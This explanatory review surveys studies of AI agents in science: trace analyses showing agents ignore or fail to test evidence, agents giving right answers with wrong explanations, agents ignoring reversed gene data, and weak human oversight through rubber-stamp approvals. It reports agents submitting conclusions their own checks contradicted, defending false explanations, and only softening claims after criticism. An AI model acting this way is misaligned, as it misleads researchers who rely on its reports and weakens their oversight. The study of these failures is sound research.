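In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester. It simulated that ester's spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted isopropyl ester as its answer. The graph of this run has an arrow marking the contradiction and no update after it.

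### What the rates count

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| It gathers evidence and does not use it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis and does not test it | 53% |
| It revises a belief because evidence refutes it | 26% |
| It brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

Agents did better at the start of an investigation. In 65 per cent of traces they based a hypothesis on evidence they had already gathered, so their problems mostly come later, when they test and revise it.

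According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the rates come from 619 traces, and the 68 per cent covers every trace in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. The figure is easy to misread because an agent could produce it while using 95 per cent of its evidence. If an agent gathers 22 results per task and has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking each one, the chance that it overlooks at least one is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68 per cent. The true rate per result may be much worse than 5 per cent, but we can't calculate it from the published figure.

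The 26 per cent figure has a similar problem, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to refute. Its trace lowers the figure even though the agent did nothing wrong. The share of refuted hypotheses that agents went on to revise would be a better measure.

Unused evidence was also most common where agents performed best. It appeared in 82 per cent of workflow traces, 66 per cent of strategic ones and 60 per cent of hypothesis-driven ones. Some of it is probably harmless, since an agent need not revise its beliefs when a message confirms that a simulation has finished. Untested claims are more worrying, because they rose to 63 per cent in the hypothesis-driven tasks, where testing matters most.

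Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude from the breakdown that agents reason in much the same way whatever the task. Converging tests stayed at or below 10 per cent in every group. This result is harder to dismiss, because repeated cycles of hypothesis and test help in identifying ions but not in running a simulation.

### How much depends on the scaffold?

If the model is responsible for these failures, a better scaffold may not help. To separate the two, the team gave each model short questions on every domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. They estimated the models' abilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

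P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a and b both at 1, a model with an ability of 0 answers correctly 27 per cent of the time, and one with an ability of 2 does so 73 per cent of the time.

The team then used these abilities, along with the task, the scaffold and the detail of the tool descriptions, to predict success on the full tasks. Estimated reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variance that the prediction explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1 per cent, the scaffold for 1.5 per cent and the tool descriptions for 0.1 per cent. The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4 per cent to "the base model", but the figure covers only the model's reasoning ability, which the team estimated from about 20 to 25 reasoning questions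 per domain.

The scaffold explains only a tiny share of the variation in scores, but that share depends on which scaffolds the paper compares. Both are simple loops that differ mainly in how the model writes its requests, so their similar results don't show that scaffolds in general matter little. The paper leaves out scaffolds with separate planners, debating agents or organised memory, and acknowledges that its scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve. Its conclusion that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the reasoning goes further than this comparison supports.

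Their second argument for it comes from an experiment they call trace intervention. They ran every task 15 times and kept the traces. They then started new runs partway through old ones, replaying the old tool calls so that the agent resumed with the same history and experimental state. Some of the old runs had succeeded and others had failed, and the agent received either the first one or two steps of a run or nearly all of it.

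In workflow tasks such as property prediction, agents succeeded more often than usual when given just one or two steps from a successful run. In the ion, spectra and synthesis-planning tasks, a good start made no difference. Agents did not carry on in the same way, and they improved only when given almost the whole solution, which left them little to work out.

But inheriting the start of a trace is different from having a scaffold that intervenes later. A scaffold could, for instance, block a final answer while the trace contains an unresolved contradiction. That rule would have blocked the isopropyl ester, but it couldn't have supplied the right molecule.

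### Limits of the trace study

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces and was also one of the models under test. On a sample of 25 traces, its labels agreed with those of human annotators 95.7 per cent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 92.6 per cent of the time. The labelling seems consistent, but an expert had revised the instructions until the labels matched their own reading of the traces, and other researchers might define "using" evidence differently. The graphs also record only what an agent wrote down, so if an agent let a result influence its next step without mentioning it, the graph would show that evidence as ignored.

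The rates also lack a human comparison. The paper says a human practitioner would adapt to the demands of each task, but its main results include no traces from people doing these tasks. Chemistry students identifying ions might also leave a result unused at least once in most sessions.

Finally, the rates may not hold for current systems because the models are old. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, so both came before the Claude Opus 4.8 agents whose papers failed their shadow evaluations. Two later experiments used newer models and avoided labelling traces step by step, but neither repeats the original design.

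### Right results with wrong explanations

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave agents a particle physics problem that already had a good solution. The agents could run a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice. Fast charged particles passing through ice give off a flash called Cherenkov light. A muon travels in a straight line, while an electron sets off a compact shower of other particles. The agents had to find out whether muons can be distinguished from electrons by the arrival times of the light at a single detector.

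One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive very soon after the first:

f_early(W) = (photons arriving less than W after the first) / (all photons in the event)

When W is about one nanosecond, the share is larger for muons because one short stretch of the muon's track sends its light straight at the detector. Claude Opus 4.6 tried the problem 20 times, five with each of four prompts.

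| Prompt | What happened in five runs |
|---|---|
| The question alone | No agent found a timing measure that worked across the tested distances, and three defended wrong explanations |
| The question and a five-step procedure | One agent chose f_early with too wide a window, four chose other measures, and none defended a wrong explanation |
| The formula and the physics behind it | All five used f_early correctly and noticed where it becomes unreliable |
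| Two candidate measures and a background note with a false claim | All five rejected the false claim, three found a sound timing measure, and one defended a wrong explanation |

The three agents that went wrong with the first prompt identified early light as important, but all three mistakenly defined "early" as the first 20 to 25 per cent of each event's own duration.

| Particle | Arrival times (nanoseconds) | Share in the first quarter of the event | Share within 1 nanosecond of the first photon |
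|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0, 0.5, 4, 8, 12 | 40% | 40% |
| Electron | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 60 | 90% | 10% |

A single late photon at 60 nanoseconds stretches the electron event so much that nearly every other photon counts as early. At close range, simulated electron events had about eight times as many photons as muon events, so they were more likely to include a late one. The agents saw a higher early share for electrons and attributed it to a compact shower producing a sharper burst of light. But in their own data from ten metres, the one-nanosecond measure gives 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, the opposite of what they claimed. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only a few photons, the agents' measure gives 0.51 for each and can't separate them.

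These agents would have passed a test at ten metres, because their measure does separate the particles at that distance. But someone who believed the explanation and moved the detector would get useless results.

In one run with the misleading note, the agent checked the note's claim against its data and correctly rejected it, but it did not check its own claim in the same way. It recommended a different measure, the overall spread of arrival times, arguing that a muon's track spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at ten metres.

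Eulig also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once with each prompt. In three of the eight runs, the agent got the right result but explained it wrongly. These included both runs with the five-step procedure, which had produced no such errors in Claude. The Gemini agents also used a different scaffold, so the model may not be the only cause.

These numbers are too small to estimate how common the problem is, and Eulig claims only that it exists. One person classified all the runs. The measure f_early is also only one of several possible good answers, and the three agents with the faulty time window used f_early to support another measure that they ranked first. Still, the model carried out the analysis well in all five runs that gave it the formula, but did not come up with the analysis in any of the five that gave it only the question.

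Eulig proposes a low-effort check, which is to use the agent's explanation to predict the result in a condition the agent did not use as support, then compare the prediction with the data. This caught four of the seven wrong explanations. Catching the other three required computing f_early, which requires already knowing a good answer. Both checks came after the classification, so they may catch a smaller share of wrong explanations in new runs. A wrong explanation can also pass if it predicts correctly in every condition tested.

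Eulig grants that scoring outcomes alone is enough when a system, such as a particle sorter fixed at ten metres, will operate only under the conditions in which it was tested. A scientific claim usually applies beyond the conditions of its test.

### Reversed gene data

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) changed the data and checked whether the agents' answers changed too. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The main test used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, all answerable from the supplied data.

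Each question had three altered versions of its data. One shuffled the order of the cells and genes but left the evidence intact, one removed the evidence for the correct answer, and one reversed that evidence so that the data supported a different option. A statistic chosen in advance confirmed that each change had the intended effect.

One question asked which gene had served as the marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The original data pointed to PECAM1, and all 16 runs on that data gave the correct answer. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from one altered version of the data and swapped its values with those of PAX7 in another.

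| Runs | Answer with PECAM1 deleted | Answer with the values swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1, with a statement that the data did not support an answer | PAX7 |
| 2 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| 11 (the rest) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The other options are familiar markers of other cells, so an agent can find the answer by elimination.

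Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy to exclude such answers. A correct answer counts only if the agent also changes its answer to match reversed evidence and, when the evidence is missing, either changes its answer or says that the data aren't enough to decide. On this question the score is 3 out of 16. Across all 18 questions, the Claude models were right 95 per cent of the time with the data and 83 per cent without it, and their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly on the original data but scored only 31 per cent on the stricter measure. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, scored highest on that measure, at 56 per cent, partly because it changed its answer without saying that evidence was missing.

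An agent might ignore reversed data because it can't analyse them, or because it already has an answer. To find out which, the researchers replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes.

| Claude models, ten gene questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

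Hiding the gene names hardly changed accuracy with the original data, so the agents could do the analysis. When the names were visible, the agents' prior knowledge of the genes often outweighed their findings. Together with the five agents that rejected the false claim about particles, this is good evidence that current agents can revise a conclusion in response to data. They do so unreliably, and already knowing a plausible answer makes them less likely to revise.

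Sticking with PECAM1 may be reasonable. A biologist who saw PAX7, a muscle stem-cell gene, active in blood vessels would suspect a labelling error. Suppose the odds in favour of PECAM1 were 99 to 1 beforehand, and the swapped data were 20 times as likely if PAX7 were the true marker as if PECAM1 were. The odds would then be 99 to 20, so PECAM1 would still have a probability of about 83 per cent. The question was also about which marker researchers had used, which swapping the data doesn't change.

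But the biologist would mention the conflict, and most runs that kept the original answer did not. Agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all reversals. The multiple-choice format partly explains how agents behaved when evidence was missing. Adding an "insufficient data" option more than halved the credit they got for unsupported answers, without lowering their accuracy on intact data.

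This experiment also exposes a weakness in process evaluation. Zhang and Li point out that two agents can produce the same trace and the same answer on the original data and still respond differently once the data change. An evaluator who reads only that trace can't tell them apart. The graphs in the trace study have the same weakness. An arrow from evidence to a conclusion shows that the agent wrote as though it had used the evidence, but not that different evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

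LLM judges did no better than answer keys at recognising runs that followed the evidence. An Opus 5.5 judge, given the original key and a condensed trace, scored a run that followed reversed evidence above one that ignored it only about 12 per cent of the time. This rate rose above 70 per cent when the researchers told the judges that matching the key was not enough.

### Were these agents built for discovery?

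*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem lies in how developers train and use LLM agents, and that larger models and better scaffolds won't solve it. The paper accepts that agents are already useful collaborators. It cites the trace study for support, but the two papers share two authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

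Bisht and colleagues use the search for a solid material that could carry lithium ions in a battery as their running example. The first difficulty is choosing the problem. People decide what an agent should search for, and AI may lead them to choose worse. Software can optimise conductivity because it is a single number, but whether a factory could make the material or anyone could recycle it is harder to score and therefore easier to leave out. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, treating whatever is easy to measure as all that matters. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics studied. That is a reason to worry about how people use AI, but it isn't evidence that an agent could never learn to choose problems well.

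Journals publish successes and leave out most failed attempts, along with the practical knowledge that experienced researchers never write down. A model trained on papers therefore sees few examples of a scientist abandoning an idea. In one study, a program trained on unpublished failed syntheses did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. Failed attempts are therefore valuable training data, and software can learn from them when it has them.

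They also object to benchmarks that reward single predictions, because an investigation is a series of decisions in which each answer should affect the next question. If a battery material conducts worse than a simulation predicted, the simulation may be missing something. A system rewarded for agreement between simulation and experiment might discard the material and learn nothing about the simulation.

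In the last stage of training, developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Bisht and colleagues' remaining argument is that this pulls models towards familiar ideas, and they ran an experiment to look for the effect.

### Do different models have different ideas?

The researchers tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI on 50 papers about AI for materials and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and inferred the hypothesis behind them, so their answers should be alike. In the other, they read the whole paper and proposed a new hypothesis to extend it, where variety would be welcome. Each model did both tasks ten times per paper, which produced 24,480 hypotheses.

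Software converted each hypothesis into a vector and measured how closely pairs of vectors aligned, with 1 meaning they pointed in exactly the same direction. The table shows the averages for new hypotheses.

| Pairs of new hypotheses | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

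Asking a rival company's model therefore gives an answer almost as similar as asking the same model again. To express this as a number of ideas, the team used the Vendi score. It takes the table of similarities among n hypotheses, divides it by n, finds the eigenvalues λ of the result and computes

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Two identical hypotheses score 1 and two completely unrelated ones score 2. Two hypotheses with a similarity of 0.64 give eigenvalues of 0.82 and 0.18, and so a score of about 1.6. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. For the biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Even ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 for materials and 7.4 for biology, so 10 is not a realistic target.

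The models' hypotheses clearly converged, but the experiment does not establish why. Bisht and colleagues say only that the convergence is consistent with the effect of preference training, and they did not compare models before and after that training. The prompt may have contributed, because it limited the answer to a single hypothesis "grounded in a gap or open question identified in the paper", and a paper usually identifies only a few. Twelve human experts given the same instruction might also converge, but the experiment had no human group.

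### Mathematics and collective correction

Bisht and colleagues do not dispute claims of autonomy in fields with fast and complete feedback, such as mathematics, where proof-checking software accepts a proof or reports the error within seconds. By contrast, a battery material can take months to make, and the measurements then need interpretation. Fast feedback helps less with choosing problems, because a proof checker accepts a trivial theorem as readily as an important one.

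The best reply to all these criticisms is that people ignore evidence too. Bisht and colleagues themselves cite psychological research from 1960 in which people failed to look for evidence against their own ideas. Science still makes progress when individual scientists are stubborn, because others review and repeat their work. On this view, an agent doesn't have to reason well at every step, as long as someone else catches its mistakes.

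Bisht and colleagues answer that AI systems should be compared with the whole scientific community, including its peer review and replication, and that models with similar ideas are unlikely to correct one another. Their experiment only partly supports this, because it measured how alike models are when they propose hypotheses, and the models could still differ when they criticise hypotheses. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer gave sound criticism, but the agent only softened its claims in response.

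Collective correction also requires someone to examine evidence that the original agent didn't select or interpret, and to be able to reject the claim. The judges that read traces of the gene analyses mostly rewarded the expected answer, but rerunning the agents on altered data revealed the problem. People, rather than AI agents, corrected A-Lab's claim to have made new materials through the kind of process the reply describes.

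## Why do the categories break down in practice?

A laboratory can turn a tool into an agent without changing the model inside it. Suppose the microbiologist connects the same LLM to her work in three ways.

| Setting | What the LLM does | What people do | King's scale | Molecular ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited answer | Writes an answer from retrieved papers | Ask the question and decide what follows | 1 | L1 |
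| Proposals for approval | Reads plate counts and proposes the next experiment | Approve or refuse each experiment | 2 | Probably L2 |
| Monitored running | Sends each experiment to a robot and uses the result to choose the next | Watch, and stop the robot if something goes wrong | 3 | L3 |

All three rows use the same LLM, so the model's name doesn't determine which class a system belongs to. The classification applies to the whole deployment, which includes the model, the scaffold, the tools, the permissions and the people around them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers increasingly build agents by changing the software around the model instead of the model itself, and lists approval gates as part of that software.

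Users change these settings too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval before each action unless the user switches on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to be replacing approval gates with monitoring, which raises the grade on the molecular ladder. The data come from one company's product, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been unusually trusting from the start.

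The company that supplies a model often can't classify a deployment either. Anthropic points out that an agent may look autonomous in the traffic Anthropic sees, even though a customer's staff review the output later.

### AlphaFold inside the Virtual Lab

Many classifications sort systems by name. ICML's *AI for Science*, a workshop description from the International Conference on Machine Learning, puts AlphaFold under "tool", A-Lab under "co-author" and The AI Scientist close to "founder". It also says the field has no shared definitions of these roles. It classes AlphaFold as a tool because biologists interpret and test its predictions. This is how AlphaFold is usually used, but the Virtual Lab used it differently.

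In July 2025, a team from Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described the Virtual Lab, a group of LLM agents with different jobs, in *Nature*. CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job* explains that a person creates a "principal investigator" agent and gives it a research question. This agent sets up specialist agents, which for a project on COVID-19 were an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. Another agent acts as a critic. The agents exchange text in "meetings" that last seconds or minutes.

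The task was to design proteins that bind to the spike of recent coronavirus variants, whose mutations help them escape existing antibodies. The agents chose nanobodies, which are small fragments of antibodies, because smaller molecules are easier to model reliably, according to Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025). The agents started from four known nanobodies and looked for useful mutations. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by researchers outside the project, describes the procedure.

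1. ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, scored each mutation for how plausible it would be in a natural protein.
2. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for several protein chains at once, predicted how the most promising mutants would fit against the spike.
3. Rosetta, the modelling package with a hand-built energy function, refined the structures and estimated how strongly they would bind.
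4. A formula gave each of the three results a weight and added them up, and the total determined which candidates went forward.

Repeated rounds produced 92 designs. People then made the proteins in bacteria and tested them. More than 90 per cent were soluble, so the mutations had not ruined them. Two designs, each with four mutations, gained new binding. One, a version of the nanobody Nb21, bound to the variants JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original virus. The other, a version of the nanobody Ty1, bound to JN.1, which Ty1 itself could not do.

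Two in 92 is about 2 per cent, but it's hard to know whether that is good, because a specialist running the same three programs might have found more or fewer. A reader who reviewed the preprint on PREreview, a site for such reviews, objected that the team had not compared the results with simpler arrangements, such as ChatGPT on its own, or checked the weights in the formula. Kim and colleagues report that agents without specialist roles often failed to agree on a strategy, but we can infer little from that about how many designs would bind. They add that binding is only a first step, because nobody had yet established how well the nanobodies neutralise the virus or whether they are safe.

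AlphaFold-Multimer did the same kind of calculation here as it would for a biologist, but agents made most of the decisions before and after it, and a weighted sum turned its output into part of a ranking. The component still works like a tool, but the system around it is an agent. This affects reliability as well as naming, because a biologist can look at a predicted structure and distrust it despite a good score, while the weighted sum uses only the score.

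Two reported figures for how much people contributed measure different things, and neither measures people's share of the decisions. CZ Biohub says human researchers wrote about 1 per cent of the words in the conversations, while James Zou, one of the project's leaders, told Stanford that he or his colleagues intervene about 1 per cent of the time. People chose the question, set the budget, built in tools that the agents requested, gave guidance at key moments and did all the laboratory work. The PREreview reviewer noted that people had also fixed file-handling errors and problems with running the tools, and doubted that all of the agents' words were useful.

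### Approval without checking

Human gates cause a different problem, because the person may approve things without checking them. Medical experiments suggest that people often accept wrong suggestions they could have caught.

In one such experiment, described in the clinical reasoning review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

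| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The comparison doesn't include radiologists working unaided, so some of the gap may come from the correct suggestions helping. The researchers also invented the suggestions and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong, so these aren't rates for any real product.

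Other experiments give lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. But the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong to begin with, so 7 per cent understates how often pathologists switched when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often they switched, but it made the resulting errors larger.

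Citations may make checking easier on average. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a literature system's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

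The harm was concentrated in cases where the system was wrong and looked well supported.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These physicians read and used the sources rather than approving answers blindly. This helped them when the system was right and misled them when it was wrong, so Chanda and colleagues distinguish the pattern from blanket automation bias. The numbers in the second row are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those already inclined to believe an answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

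None of these studies tested scientists approving an agent's experiments, which are usually harder to check because nobody knows the right answer yet. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. In the earlier example of an agent that writes 20 dangerous procedures in every 1,000, the checker let only two through. A checker who caught three in ten would let 14 through, but the deployment would get the same grade because it would still have its gate.

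### More results than people can review

AI systems can produce papers faster than a careful reviewer can check them. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS), from a company called Analemma, writes machine-learning papers without human help. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) reports that FARS produced more than 166 papers in 417 hours of continuous running, or one about every two and a half hours. If a proper review took five hours, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 21 weeks to review what FARS wrote in less than three.

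AGON, a system intended for any scientific field, is designed around the same imbalance. A person supplies a topic in one to three paragraphs, along with up to five papers to start from. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) say in *AGON* that their agents went through thousands of rounds of proposing, coding and auditing in three months, across more than ten fields. They call the human scientist the final adversary, who can block any output. But the software that assigns the work also ran for a month with no human intervention. Since the work doesn't have to wait for the scientist's approval, the power to block it is a form of monitoring, and its effect depends on how many of the thousands of rounds anyone looks at.

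Pal and Mueller propose software that maps papers by topic, extracts recurring criticisms from their reviews and picks out unusual or doubtful papers for a person to read. They tried it on 103 of the FARS papers, using review scores from PaperReview.ai, an automated reviewer that rated about three quarters of them as acceptable. This is a reasonable way to find known kinds of weakness, and Pal and Mueller don't claim that it validates anything. But if the automated reviewer misses a flaw in a paper, that paper may never reach a person.

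Reading some papers at random would help, but a small sample gives limited assurance. If 17 of the 166 papers had a serious flaw, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in ten.

### Choices that readers don't see

People can also influence a result by how they word the question, even when they don't approve anything. Kim and colleagues warn that the quality of the Virtual Lab's work depends heavily on how people word its agendas. For example, Stanford presents the choice of nanobodies as the agents' own unorthodox idea, but CZ Biohub describes the research question as "designing antibodies or Nanobodies". If the prompt used similar words, the agents were choosing between two options that people had named. The agents also had instructions to avoid ideas that would be too expensive to test, which would favour small changes to known proteins. Any laboratory head gives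 guidance like this, but readers need to see it before crediting the agents with the strategy.

Selecting among finished runs is harder to detect. Suppose a system finds the right explanation in 10 per cent of its runs. If a team runs it 20 times, the chance that at least one run is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If the team then recognises the best result and publishes only that one, it looks to a reader like the work of a system that nearly always succeeds.

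A team can report runs selectively without being dishonest. Someone may delete 12 runs because of a bug, drop six as uninteresting and regard the last two as the real experiment. Lu and colleagues disclosed that they had picked The AI Scientist's workshop papers by hand, so readers can allow for it. Choosing the best run also takes scientific judgement, since someone has to recognise a good explanation. If the team doesn't report the selection, readers credit the system with a success rate it doesn't have and a decision that a person made.

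### Finishing a workflow and settling a question

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* that a system's conclusions could lack scientific standing even if its deployment has no gates, no hidden selection and a complete research loop. They use "workflow closure" to mean that a system goes from idea to experiment to written paper without human intervention, and evaluates its own output along the way. Scientific closure requires that people and tests outside the system can count against its conclusions. They describe three ways a system can have workflow closure without scientific closure, which the examples in the table apply to the resistant bacterium.

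| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective collapse | One score replaces several scientific aims | Told to maximise the growth lost when a pump blocker is added, the agent raises the dose until the blocker poisons any bacterium |
| Validation collapse | The system, or something very like it, checks its own work | A second copy of the LLM approves the result because it also assumes that the blocker affects only pumps |
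| Acceptance collapse | Work ends with a score or a finished paper that no outsider tests | The report gets a high automated rating, and no other laboratory receives the strain or the protocol |

One failure makes the next more likely. A single score is easy to check internally, so the designers feel little need for an outside test. Once an internal check seems sufficient, they can treat a finished paper as the end of the work. The system then gets better at making its papers look complete.

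The clearest case in Wang and colleagues' audit is autoresearch, a short program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent changes some code, measures the result against a benchmark, keeps the change if the score improves and repeats. They examined 21 systems of this general kind and judged how strongly each showed the three failures. Objective collapse was strong in 17 systems, validation collapse in 15 and acceptance collapse in 19. Twelve systems showed all three strongly, and all 21 showed each failure to some degree. The AI Scientist did better than most because real reviewers judged its papers, but they did so only after the system had finished, so their verdict didn't affect its research.

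These figures partly reflect the audit's design. The definition of workflow closure includes self-evaluation, and the audit left out systems built around laboratory work, so it was likely to find a lot of internal validation. Wang and colleagues say the rates are not estimates for AI in science generally. The more useful finding is that the checks some systems had added did not make independent validation a condition for continuing. For example, one system verified that its citations existed, and another had a different company's model review the work.

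The exceptions come from outside the 21. Robin, which looked for treatments for an eye disease, counted a drug candidate as confirmed only after laboratory tests on cells. CRISPR-GPT, which plans gene-editing experiments, requires an expert to sign off at critical points. Both depend on people, which lowers their grades on the autonomy scales. Wang and colleagues count this dependence in the systems' favour because it exposes them to something they don't control. For CRISPR-GPT, this helps only if the expert really checks, and the mammogram experiment is a reason not to assume that.

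One objection is that outside tests are too slow to include in every round. Wang and colleagues accept this and ask for them only when a result becomes a claim that others are meant to rely on. Another objection is that several different models could check one another. Wang and colleagues reply that these models can share blind spots, a worry that Bisht and colleagues also raised.

The hardest objection is that human science also relies on crude scores and imperfect reviews. Wang and colleagues concede that much machine-learning research by people would fail their third test. They answer that separate laboratories, with different methods and motives, slow the spread of human errors, while an automated system can go from idea to finished paper before anyone else is involved. This is a good reason for caution about speed, but a weaker argument about any single paper, because outsiders can test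 a published claim whoever wrote it, as A-Lab's critics did. Acceptance collapse is best understood as a gap in a system's design, which outsiders may later fill if they have the time and materials.

### Records that make a classification checkable

Wang and colleagues suggest three records, one for each failure. An objective ledger lists the aims, the evidence on each and the trade-offs between them. A validator provenance record shows who or what checked each claim, how independent the checker was and whether the check changed what the system did next. A claim package breaks a paper into separate claims and supplies the data, code, failed cases and instructions that an outsider would need to contest them.

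These records would help a reader decide whether to believe a result. To classify the deployment that produced it, the reader also needs to know who made each decision. A log could contain four kinds of entry, shown here with invented examples.

| Entry | Example | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The agent chose to test for a pump before an enzyme, and no person was involved | Which steps of the research loop the software controlled |
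| Gates | Work stopped for approval, and the microbiologist approved it six seconds later without opening the data | Whether approval was required, and whether anyone examined the evidence |
| Rejected outputs | The team discarded runs 1 to 19, with a reason for each | How often the system succeeds, and who picked the published run |
| Human edits | A technician corrected a file path, and the microbiologist added enzymes to the prompt | Whether people made repairs or supplied scientific ideas |

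Some systems already keep parts of this record. The Virtual Lab saves a transcript of every meeting, and AGON stores each project's drafts, decisions and failures. But a transcript of the agents' meetings won't include a repair that someone made to a file between meetings unless that person records it. The scaffold should also log times, approvals and tool results automatically, because an LLM's account of what it did may leave things out.

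If an approval log shows that a reviewer approved 397 of 400 proposals, the agent may be excellent or the reviewer may be inattentive. The laboratory could find out by hiding 20 proposals with known errors among the real ones, and stopping any that were approved from reaching the equipment. The reviewer would be a working check if they caught 18 of the 20, but not if they caught only four.

Even a complete log can't show what the agent would have concluded from different results, which is the limitation Zhang and Li found with altered gene data. The log should therefore include the original data, the prompts and the exact versions of the model and scaffold, so that others can change the evidence and run the agent again. It should also record every change to the permissions, because a classification made in February no longer applies if the laboratory switches on automatic approval in March.

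## Where do patent offices, journals and safety proposals draw the line?

A detailed log can help a reader judge one result, but patent offices, journals and lawmakers need rules that cover every system. Patent offices ask who conceived the invention, and journal editors ask who can be held accountable for a paper. Most safety proposals base their rules on whether a system pursues goals.

### Patents and conception

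A US patent application must name an inventor. In July 2019 Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, applied for patents on a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container" and named his program DABUS as the sole inventor. He said he had not contributed to the conception of either. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) treated the applications as incomplete, and Thaler's challenge reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit as *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022).

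The judges looked only at the Patent Act, which defines an inventor as an "individual". In US statutes that word ordinarily means a human being, and the Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself". The judges did not examine whether DABUS had invented anything, because the USPTO had not disputed Thaler's account. Thaler argued that patents for AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation, but the judges replied that a policy argument cannot override clear text. They also considered South Africa's decision to grant patents naming DABUS irrelevant to the meaning of a US law. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi) reports that patent law in the EU and India also requires human inventors.

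The ruling left open whether a person who invents something with AI's help can patent it. The USPTO first answered this in February 2024 by applying the Pannu factors, which test whether someone contributed enough to count as an inventor. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice, make a contribution that is substantial relative to the whole invention, and do more than explain what the field already knows.

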